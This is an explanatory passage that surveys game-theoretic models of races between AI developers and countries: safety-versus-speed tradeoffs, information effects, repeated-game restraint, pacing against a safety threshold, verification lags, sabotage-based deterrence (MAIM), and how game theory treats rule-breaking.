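| Case | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

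The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know more. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on their enmity and on how much capability matters. Adding teams generally raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, mainly the weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

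In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the case of complete ignorance was close to reality, because research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed. The case is less realistic now that public tests rank the leading companies' released models.

Their result about information also depends on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) replaces this rule with one in which a lead only improves a team's odds of winning. The more a small lead improves those odds, the more decisive the race. Learning about a rival's capability then has two effects. Teams compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut corners on safety if they turn out to be close. The second effect is larger only when the race is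 highly decisive. Otherwise, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. The case for hiding capabilities from rivals is therefore weak if luck plays a large part in AI research.

The same paper drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. The race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions count, partly because the loser is usually the less capable team, which takes the fewest precautions. Each team can also rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own, as countries do when they leave it to others to reduce carbon emissions.

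### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams differ in ability but have no budgets. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed and AGI becomes more likely to end in doom. Beyond a critical number of firms, the firms still race for AGI even though its expected value to them is negative.

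A much simpler race than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose the firms in an industry split 12 units of resources equally. Each unit a firm spends on speed adds 10 percentage points to the yearly rate at which AGI arrives, and firms discount the future by 10% a year. The winner's chance of causing doom equals the share of its resources it spent on speed. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and doom is worth −1 to every firm.

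| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of doom | What each firm expects when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | +0.73 |
| 2 | 22% | +0.17 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 6 | 28% | −0.16 |
| 12 | 30% | −0.24 |

A single firm has nobody to beat, so moving faster only gets it the prize sooner. When there are rivals, moving faster also raises its chance of winning and lowers theirs. A firm's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, which happens half the time with two firms and one time in twelve with twelve firms.

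With more than three firms, each would prefer that AGI never arrived, but none gains by leaving the race. With six firms, a firm that stays in expects to lose 0.12 in today's value. If it left and the other five continued, it would expect to lose 0.21, because it would still be exposed to doom but would have given up its chance of the prize. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. It would explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology that might cause it.

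Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but that they lower the chance of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raise it when there are more. In the simplified race, raising each firm's budget from 1 unit to 10 lowers the chance of doom from 24% to 21% with two firms, makes no difference with three, and raises it from 27% to 29% with six.

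This happens because firms differ in whether they want AGI sooner or later. Two firms that expect to gain from AGI want it soon. Larger budgets bring it close anyway, so these firms gain less from rushing and can spend a larger share on safety. Six firms that expect to lose from AGI have a reason to delay it. But when every firm has a large budget, AGI will arrive soon whatever any one firm does, so each has less reason to go slowly.

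In an industry with few firms, limiting access to chips could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris, the researchers see merit in limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. They also favour a public AI project that puts safety first, because private firms would become more careful in response.

The prize is only one cause of such results. A firm also ignores much of the danger because others bear it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the two causes. In its model, three labs go through a period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety and decides how to divide the rest between research on stronger models and serving customers. Knowledge about safety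 builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

In Gan's scenario, which does not estimate the real risk, racing labs take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. Removing the prize the labs compete for closes more than 90% of the gap between the two risks if the calculation takes that step first. The prize accounts for a smaller share if the calculation first makes each lab bear all the danger it causes. Averaged over both orders, the prize's share is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

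In this model, spending more on safety without slowing down reduces risk much less than a slowdown does. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety would lower the risk from 75% to 54%. Much of the benefit of a slowdown comes from the extra months, and half of the ordinary learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power.

A lab can do more safety work without slowing its research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a lab that can take computing power for safety from its customers instead of from research. At the paper's standard budget for lost customer services, doing this early cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the result under the best rule tested that also slows research. A lab that would lose the race by slowing down might still be willing to serve fewer customers for a while, although its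 customers also pay for the race.

### When developers copy whoever is doing well

All these models assume that developers work out their best response to one another. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies of those who earn more. As in the safe-or-unsafe race, precautions cost money and slow a developer down. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, whether or not it finishes first. Developers follow one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or reciprocate, which means starting safe and then copying the other developer's last move.

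If the final prize is near and large, it outweighs anything a developer earns along the way. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but have a 60% chance of a setback. If the prize is worth 1 and earnings are measured per round, finishing 1.5 times as fast multiplies earnings by 1.5. Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers get 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.3 each on average. An unsafe developer competing with a safe one takes the whole prize and gets 1 × 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6 on average, while the safe one gets nothing.

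Developers would all do better if they were all safe. But in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, unsafe developers average 0.45 and safe ones 0.25, so developers copy the unsafe ones. If s is the speed of unsafe development, developers as a group do better with safety when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but safety spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). For a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, and argue that regulating a short race helps only in this zone, because risk-taking benefits developers when the risk is lower and they become safe without regulation when it is higher.

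Reciprocity doesn't help when the prize is near. A reciprocator plays safe in the first round, falls half a step behind an unsafe rival, and then matches the rival's speed but never catches up. The rival takes the whole prize, and retaliation only slightly reduces what it earns along the way.

When the prize is far off, what developers earn along the way matters most, and retaliation affects nearly all of those earnings. Suppose each round brings a benefit of 4, which two developers share in proportion to their speed, and precautions cost 1. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round. With a 55% risk of a setback and no regulator, an unsafe developer expects to earn 1.08 per round against one that is always safe, so unsafe development spreads. Against a reciprocator, which responds by becoming unsafe too, the unsafe developer gets the larger share only once. After that, both are unsafe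 and each expects only 0.9 per round, while two reciprocators earn 1 each. Developers who copy the most successful therefore copy reciprocators.

With these figures, safety depends on reciprocity when the risk is between 50% and 58%. Above 58%, developers who are always safe can persist without it. Below 50%, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that society may even need to encourage risk-taking when the prize is distant and the risk is low. But they measure social welfare by developers' average earnings, which exclude harm to everyone else.

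One objection is that developers in the model imitate success rather than choose strategically. Imitation requires many races and many developers to learn from, while the race to AGI may happen once, among a handful of companies that employ people to think ahead. In the short race with a speed of 1.5, once the risk is above 67%, an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets less than the 0.5 it would get by being safe, which makes the game a stag hunt. Imitation still leads to unsafe development up to a risk of 78%, because it favours whatever does better against a mixed population. Companies that could talk to each other might coordinate on safety between those two levels of risk.

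Thinking ahead can also make developers less safe. In a long race, a developer could reciprocate for years and then cut safety to finish first once the prize was within reach. None of the three strategies allows for this, so the model probably makes reciprocity look more reliable than it is. But companies do copy one another's practices, and investors reward whoever seems to be winning, so imitation may fairly describe how safety habits spread between product launches, if not how developers act near the end of a race. Experiments such as those in *Humans Are More Diverse* avoid assuming imitation by letting players of a similar game make their own decisions.

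### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to go first

A developer can also skimp on safety after building a system, by releasing it before testing it properly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms whose systems may be unsafe in *AI Safety and Competition*. Each firm can release its system immediately or delay release to test it. Tests are imperfect, but a release shows everyone whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. The firm that releases first gets a lasting market advantage.

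That advantage can lead both firms to release early even though they would make more money together by waiting. The danger of premature release rises when the two systems are similar, as they are when developers build on the same methods. If one firm's system turns out to be safe, a similar rival system probably is too, so the firm will have a competitor and its head start will be worth more. In some cases there are two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release early, and a firm releases early only because it fears the other will.

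Similar systems can also lead fewer firms to release than would serve their joint interest. When a rival's release would reveal whether a firm's own system is safe, and tests reveal little, each firm prefers to let the other try first. In the model, firms go from releasing too early to waiting in this way as systems become more likely to be unsafe. When the danger is higher still, no firm releases early, whether the firms compete or cooperate. These results depend on firms being able to withdraw an unsafe system, which they couldn't do if the first failure were final.

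The "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute commentary described concerns failures of that last kind. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who can deploy AGI now or wait while safety research continues. Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 100 in a disaster. If V is the value of a safe AGI and the winner takes all of it, the first to deploy expects 0.5V − 50 − 10, and the other expects −50. The expected loss of 50 is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Deploying first is better than coming second when V is above 20, but it has a positive expected value only when V is above 120.

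The suicide region runs from 20 to 120. Within it, both players rush to deploy although they expect to lose by it. If a disaster cost 1,000, the region would run from 20 to 1,020, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without deterring anyone. Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, since a cost that only one player bears doesn't cancel out. Sharing the prize would also help. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) uses Tan's model to derive how much sharing is needed. In this example, the region disappears only if the runner-up gets at least 45% of the prize.

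Like the Lowy Institute commentary, the model assumes that the other player will go ahead. Tan presents it as a model of a race already under way, whereas RAND models the choice before a race starts. The model also assumes that a deployment is equally dangerous whoever goes first. In Armstrong's race, a disaster hurts every team equally, but teams still choose some safety because each controls how dangerous its own victory would be.

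### Why the models disagree

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached the opposite result about the number of rivals a year before the NBER model of firms and budgets, which Polborn also worked on. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but they may cross an unknown threshold and destroy everyone. Two competitors are more reckless than one, but adding more competitors makes everyone more careful, provided that the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe.

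In the table, a dash means that the model doesn't vary the factor.

| Model | More rivals | More information | More resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more danger | More danger than if nobody knows any capability | – |
| Emery and colleagues | – | Knowing a rival's capability lowers the danger, unless small leads are decisive | – |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More danger | – | Less danger with few firms, more with many |
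| Gan | Each lab races harder | Publishing all findings at once slows the labs down | – |
| Han and colleagues | A wider dilemma zone | – | – |
| Choi and colleagues | – | Better tests can help or hurt | – |
| Tan | – | Smaller disasters don't slow the race | – |
| Polborn | Less danger beyond two, if winning is worth less than a catastrophe costs | – | – |

Armstrong's and Polborn's models differ on the effect of adding rivals because they differ on whose carelessness can cause a disaster. In Armstrong's model, only the winner's system can cause one, so a team with a 10% chance of winning has little to fear from its own carelessness. In Polborn's, the most reckless player determines the danger, whoever wins. A player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's therefore bears the full risk however many rivals it has, but gains less as the number of rivals grows. If players are evenly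 matched and their odds are proportional to strength, becoming 1% stronger adds about 0.25 percentage points to a player's chance of winning against one rival, but only 0.09 against nine.

Polborn's assumption seems closer to the present situation, in which several companies run powerful systems at once. But it implies that ten equally reckless companies are no more dangerous than one. If each company's system had its own 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten companies would together pose a risk of about 40%. Gan also finds that when each lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

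The models that vary information differ in what kind they vary. Armstrong and Emery and their colleagues ask what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are, which can tell them that the race is close. Gan considers labs that publish their discoveries, so that nobody can get ahead. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms learn whether a rival has stopped, and they push the technology further when they take longer to find out. Requiring companies to publish their test scores could therefore intensify a close race, while requiring them to reveal how fast they are developing new systems could calm it.

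Only Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say what extra resources do, and their answer depends on which side of the cutoff the industry is on. In the simplified race with 12 units, the cutoff is three firms if doom is as bad as winning is good, and seven if doom is only a fifth as bad. It never falls below two, however bad doom is. An industry with four or five leading developers could be on either side, depending on how much their leaders want to win.

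## Can rivals slow down together without an outside enforcer?

A fine for racing can make a treaty worth keeping, but there is no authority above the United States and China to collect it. Rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can instead make cheating unprofitable by how they respond to it. For AI, this depends on how quickly a developer would notice that a rival had sped up, and whether it could still respond effectively.

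### How repetition can sustain restraint

In a *repeated game*, the same players play many rounds and can respond to what happened in earlier ones. Suppose Alpha and Beta play their original prisoner's dilemma in every round. Each gets 6 if both hold back and 5 if both press ahead. If only one presses ahead, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. Suppose also that both use *grim trigger*, a strategy of holding back until someone presses ahead, and then pressing ahead forever.

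A company that cheats gains 1 in the round in which it cheats (7 instead of 6) and loses 1 in every later round (5 instead of 6). The weight it gives those later losses depends on its *discount factor*, δ, which is the value today of getting 1 in the next round. The later losses are together equivalent to losing δ + δ² + δ³ + … today, which equals δ/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.4, this loss is about 0.67, so the company does better by cheating. If δ is 0.5, the loss is exactly 1 and cancels the gain. Restraint therefore lasts if δ is at least 0.5. For other payoffs, the minimum δ is (T − R)/(T − P).

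The discount factor depends on how impatient a company is and how likely it thinks another round is. A company that values the next round's payoffs at 90% of today's, and expects an 80% chance of another round, has a discount factor of 0.72.

If both companies follow grim trigger, neither ever presses ahead, so the punishment never happens. Game theorists say it lies *off the path of play*. The companies hold back only to avoid this punishment, so the threat of it has to be believable. It is believable here because a company's best response to a rival that will press ahead forever is to press ahead too.

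Under grim trigger, one misunderstanding would end restraint for good. *Tit for tat*, which the reciprocating developers use in the simulation by Han and colleagues, is milder because a player only copies the other's last move. With these payoffs, it also deters cheating once δ reaches 0.5. But its threat is harder to believe. If Beta slips once and both companies keep copying, they take turns pressing ahead alone and average 5 a round instead of 6, so a patient Alpha would do better to overlook the slip.

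The *folk theorem* shows that sufficiently patient players can also sustain many other arrangements, with any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. Alpha and Beta can each secure 5 by always pressing ahead. They could therefore agree to hold back in every round, for 6 each. They could also agree to hold back except in every fourth round, when Alpha alone presses ahead, which gives Alpha an average of 6.25 and Beta 5.25. Pressing ahead forever is an equilibrium as well, so the theorem shows that restraint is possible among patient rivals but gives no reason to expect it.

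All of these ways of sustaining restraint depend on future rounds. If the companies know which round is the last, restraint unravels, as in the earlier ten-round example. The same happens if they know that the future will soon matter too little to them. Suppose they know that δ will fall to 0.4 for good in round 20. Nothing can sustain restraint from then on, so holding back in round 19 earns a company nothing later, and the same reasoning then applies to round 18 and each round before it. In a stag hunt, restraint can survive a known last round, because each company still prefers to hold back if it expects the other to.

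### When winning ends the game

The race to AGI fits this theory badly, because a rival that cheats might win before anyone could punish it. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a one-time event that ends the game, and extend their one-shot model to a race over time. In each round, each of two countries chooses baseline or accelerated development. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, so they collect benefits from ordinary progress and play again. With probability 1 − p, it arrives and they get the payoffs of the one-shot model. The winner gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerated in that round.

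The interim benefit per round is C for each country if both hold back and D for each if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets F. Under grim trigger, both countries keep holding back if

c + [p/(1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p) × (0.5 − x)(A − B) + p × (F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by cheating, and the right side is what it gains.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | The danger a cheat brings on itself, since both countries then accelerate until AGI arrives |
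| p/(1 − p) | The average number of rounds of interim benefits before AGI |
| C − D | How much better those benefits are in each round if both hold back |
| (1 − p) × (0.5 − x)(A − B) | The value of a head start, times the chance that AGI arrives in the round of cheating |
| p × (F − D) | The extra interim benefit of one round of accelerating alone, times the chance that AGI does not arrive in that round |

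Suppose first that the interim benefits are the same whatever the countries do. The condition then holds if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is less than c divided by the value of a head start. In the earlier example, a head start was worth 16 and c was 10, which made the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma. When that game is repeated, restraint can survive as long as the chance is below 62.5% in each round, because a country that cheats suffers the danger for certain but gets its head start only if AGI arrives before its rival responds.

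A round is therefore best understood as the time a country takes to notice cheating and react. Suppose c is only 2, so the chance of AGI in a round must be below 12.5% for restraint to last. Suppose also that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any year. Restraint fails if each country takes a year to react, but survives if each takes six months, because the chance of AGI in six months is about 11%.

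Interim benefits can overturn this result. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is stable when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that C is greater than D. That condition may not hold for AI, since faster progress also brings better products sooner. Suppose c is 10 again, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and joint acceleration brings 1 more per round than joint restraint. Over an average of nine rounds, a country forgoes 9 by holding back, which leaves only 1 of the 10 it gains by avoiding the danger. Restraint fails because a head start is worth more than that, at 1.6 after allowing for the small chance that it matters. In this case, a longer wait for AGI makes restraint harder to keep.

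Abraham and colleagues also assume that p never changes. If both countries expected AGI to become much more likely at some known point, they could lose their reason to hold back at that point, and therefore in each period before it.

### Pacing against a safety threshold

In RAND's model, a lead lasts only one round, because the odds of coming first depend on what the two countries are doing when AGI arrives. A real developer that sprinted for a year would keep what it had learned. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh therefore model two firms, each with a capability equal to the sum of its past progress. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), so a firm that pauses can start again whenever it likes.

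A safety threshold represents the state of safety research or of society's preparation, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below it. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster rate, called the *hazard*, may increase with that firm's distance above the threshold. If the firm pauses above the threshold, the danger lasts until it catches up.

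Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Each firm's profits grow at α − β if both race, and at g(α − β) if both move at speed g.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing. In the *racing profile*, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance at speed g, so they are never in danger. A firm that falls behind its rival races to catch up. A firm that is ahead may race for a while but then waits for its rival or the threshold, unless it does better by racing forever.

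Suppose two firms start level at the threshold and discount the future at r = 0.25 a year, with α − β = 0.2, g = 0.5, and a constant hazard λ above the threshold. A stream of profit that starts at 1 a year and grows at a rate k is worth 1/(r + λ − k). Under joint pacing, there is no hazard and profit grows at 0.1, so the stream is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or 6.67 times current yearly profit. Under joint racing, profit grows at 0.2, so the stream is worth 1/(0.25 + λ − 0.2), or 1/(0.05 + λ). The two are equal when λ is 0.1, or a yearly chance of disaster of about 9.5%. At any higher λ, both firms would be better off pacing together.

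A firm might still cheat on an outcome that both prefer, so the paper derives separate cutoffs for when each profile is an equilibrium. These equilibria are *Markov perfect*: each firm's choice depends only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, and neither firm could do better from any position by changing its strategy alone. With a constant hazard, pacing is an equilibrium if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is one if λ is at most (1 − g)α.

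In the example, the lower cutoff is 0.1, the same hazard at which joint pacing overtakes joint racing. Calculating the upper cutoff requires a value for α itself. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the upper cutoff is 0.25.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Which profile is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 5 | Both |
| 0.20 | 6.7 | 4 | Both |
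| 0.30 | 6.7 | 2.9 | Pacing only |

The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses more profit by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that paces for a year ends up half a unit less capable than if it had raced, which lowers its later profits by roughly 25%. If its rival paces too, it regains about 15 of those percentage points and loses about 10% overall. Avoiding a year of danger is worth the 10% loss once the hazard passes 0.1, but it is worth the 25% loss only above 0.25.

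Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Both prefer pacing, but one firm can't bring it about by slowing down if the other will race regardless. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm with a small lead over a rival that never slows. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races, it gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. If it races straight away, it gets 0.3448, about 1.5% more, so it races.

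The name "pacing only" is slightly too strong for the highest range. A firm that is ahead in that range would slow down even if its rival never did, because its own speed determines the danger. But a firm that is exactly level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

In the pacing profile, a firm that pulls ahead finds its rival racing after it, so breaking away starts a race that both would rather have avoided. Neither firm punishes the other for past departures. Fudenberg and Koh also examine grim trigger, in which firms respond to any departure from pacing by racing forever. They find that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is sustainable exactly when it is worth more to both firms than joint racing, so the threat of permanent racing doesn't extend the range in which pacing is possible. Above the upper cutoff, a firm that was ahead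 could not credibly threaten to race forever, but pacing no longer needs the threat.

Patience matters less here than in the folk theorem. When the hazard is constant, the discount rate doesn't appear in either cutoff. Each firm sees the other's speed at once, so a firm that cheats can't profit before the other responds. Patience helps if the hazard grows as firms move further beyond the threshold, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later in the race.

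Faster safety research lowers the danger needed to justify pacing, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.04 and 0.1. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk, even when safety research moves at almost full speed.

The example starts at the threshold, but developers could already be beyond it. Two firms that are level would then have to pause while still in danger. With a hazard of 0.15, they would pause if safety could catch up within about 1.3 years, and otherwise keep racing. With a hazard of 0.2, the limit would be two years. Firms can therefore reject a slowdown that they would have accepted earlier.

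The best arrangement for the firms is also not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in part of the middle range, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The condition is r + λ < α, which holds in the example for every hazard from 0.1 up to 0.25. Each firm tolerates the other's turn because its own comes later. This form of cooperation exposes everyone else to the danger.

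### Hidden progress

Firms in the basic model can see each other's capabilities at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh allow for private systems by adding a lag between building a system and deploying it. By the time the rival discovers a breach, the firm that cheated has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

With the figures above and a hazard of 0.15, joint pacing can hold with a lag of up to about 2.4 years. The limit falls to about 11 months at a hazard of 0.12 and to just over five months at 0.11. Below 0.1, pacing fails however short the lag is, and at 0.25 or above it can hold with any lag. Prompt information therefore matters most when joint pacing is only slightly better than racing. Joint racing remains an equilibrium outcome at every lag, so even perfect inspections would not guarantee that firms slowed down.

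These limits assume that a hidden system brings neither profit nor danger until its release. That is a strong assumption for AI, since a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. If hidden systems speed up research, a cheater's lead grows faster and the tolerable lag is shorter. If they can also cause a disaster before release, cheating becomes more dangerous for the cheater, which favours pacing.

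Verification has to reveal how capable a company's internal systems are and how quickly they are improving, early enough for a rival to respond before the lead becomes worth having. Inspecting only released products would uncover a breach after it had already damaged the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to disclose their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Abraham and colleagues note that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating, and that countries also need to be able to show credibly that they are holding back.

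The firms must also be able to tell how far safety research has advanced. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both can see the threshold. Two real companies could agree on how capable a system is and still disagree about whether safety research has caught up with it.

When trust is low, better monitoring can make it harder for rivals to stop together. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can only stop permanently and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that its rival may never stop. If this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With somewhat more trust, firms can stop together at an agreed time, but fast monitoring gives each a reason to keep going until it sees the other stop.

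In one example, the hazard is 1, so racing firms meet disaster after a year on average if the rates are yearly. Suppose each firm sees an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, waiting for proof is too dangerous, and the firms can agree to stop at once. If the delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for the other and neither stops. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rival that is willing to follow will do so quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement that a large improvement would support. This result depends on stops being permanent. If firms could resume, they would be much less wary of stopping first.

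### Threatening sabotage

Racing in response is a weak punishment if the cheat is about to win. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a stronger one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarises their argument that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent geopolitical advantage, and that each would threaten to sabotage any project it saw as an imminent threat to its survival. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

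*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes threats of sabotage that could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. If the threat works, countries police themselves and no attack takes place. As precedents, the paper cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's.

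Sabotage solves the problem that AGI poses for repeated games, because it punishes a cheat before the cheat can win and end the game. It can deter cheating even if it might fail. In RAND's one-shot model with c at 10, a country gets 60 if both hold back and 66 if it accelerates alone. If successful sabotage would leave the cheat with 34, the payoff of a country whose rival accelerates alone, then a chance of success of about 19% is enough to make cheating worse than restraint on average.

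The other country would carry out its threat of sabotage only if that left it better off than the alternative. Suppose sabotage would restore mutual restraint, worth 60. If the country can still catch up, it could instead accelerate too and get 50, so sabotage is better only if the expected loss from retaliation is below 10. If it is too late to catch up, the alternative is worth 34, and the country would accept an expected loss of up to 26. The threat is therefore most credible near the end of a race, when a mistake about the rival's progress would also be most dangerous.

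*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) examines such mistakes and argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. A state that underestimates its rival may act too late, and one that overestimates it may attack a project that posed no threat. The second mistake could lead to war, whereas the worst response to a supposed breach in Fudenberg and Koh's models is another race.

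The danger of escalation could also grow as defences improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, but worry that better surveillance and security may make covert sabotage impossible. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* places the proposal in the history of preventive wars, which great powers have sometimes started because they feared a rival's rise.

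The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, questions in *Refining MAIM* whether sabotage could stop a state's progress or only delay it. If an attack delays a rival by only a few months, the attacker risks retaliation and soon faces the same choice again, which makes the threat of sabotage less credible. MIRI also argues that the proposal lacks clear red lines that states could monitor, and that enormous stakes and uncertainty would make each side's calculations volatile.

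Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence is the best option available, given the right stabilising measures. MIRI agrees with them that states can't be expected to accept a rival's unrestricted AI development, but they disagree about whether the prospect of the states' likely reaction can restrain both sides without an attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's projects and to sabotage them if necessary. Hiding a project to protect it from attack would reduce that visibility, and hardening data centres would weaken the rival's threat. Both are ordinary precautions against theft and espionage, so a rival could not easily tell whether a state was protecting its secrets or preparing to break out.

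## Can a player break the rules of a game?

In the models of a joint slowdown, cheating is one of the moves a player can choose. In RAND's table, a country that accelerates while its rival holds back gets a payoff of 66, whether or not it had promised to hold back. But people who draft treaties use "cheating" to mean doing something that a rule forbids, which game theory has trouble representing.

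In classical game theory, a player can't break the rules, because the rules define the game and anyone who departs from them has stopped playing it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* takes the rules as given and compares them to the physical basis of a society. People build an "accepted standard of behavior" on that basis and, unlike the rules, the standard can be broken.

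Suppose three companies are dividing a prize of 12, and any two can impose a division on the third. One possible standard is that two of them take 6 each. If A and B do so, C can tempt A away by offering it 8 and keeping 4, which violates the standard. But B and C can then overturn that deal by taking 6 each, which gives both of them more and restores the standard. Von Neumann and Morgenstern call a standard stable if no arrangement that conforms to it can overturn another that does, and every arrangement that doesn't conform can be overturned by one that does. A pact between AI companies would be a standard in this sense rather than a rule, because the companies that sign it could still physically go on building.

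In *What Is a Game?* (1967), the philosopher Bernard Suits took a similar view of sports and board games. He argued that nobody can really win a game without playing it, or play it without obeying its rules. A golfer who lies about the score may get the trophy but hasn't won. Yet Suits also pointed out that a chess player can physically move a knight along a diagonal, although the move is illegal. A model of cheating has to include such moves and mark them as illegal.

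### Two ways to read a model

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, contrasts two views of what a game model describes. In the classical view, which he associates with John Nash, a model describes everything that is physically possible in a situation. Rubinstein defends the view, which owes something to Robert Aumann, that a model describes the factors the decision makers perceive as relevant, even if these don't match the physical facts.

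*Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) points out that rule breaking disappears on both views. Suppose two AI companies have promised each other to pause. If the model contains every physically possible move, building in secret is one of them, with a payoff like any other. Calling it a breach doesn't change the company's choice, because the company compares consequences, and the payoffs already include any guilt or loss of reputation. If the model contains only the moves that the pact allows, building in secret isn't one of them. A company that does it is playing a different game, and the model can't represent the move from one game to the other.

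### The full game and the restricted game

Muthoo, an economist, and Shepsle, a political scientist, avoid this problem by using two games. The *full game* contains every physically possible move at every point where a player chooses. Removing some of its branches, which they call pruning, leaves a *restricted game*. They define an institution as a restricted game. A player breaks the rules by choosing a move that is in the full game but not in the restricted one.

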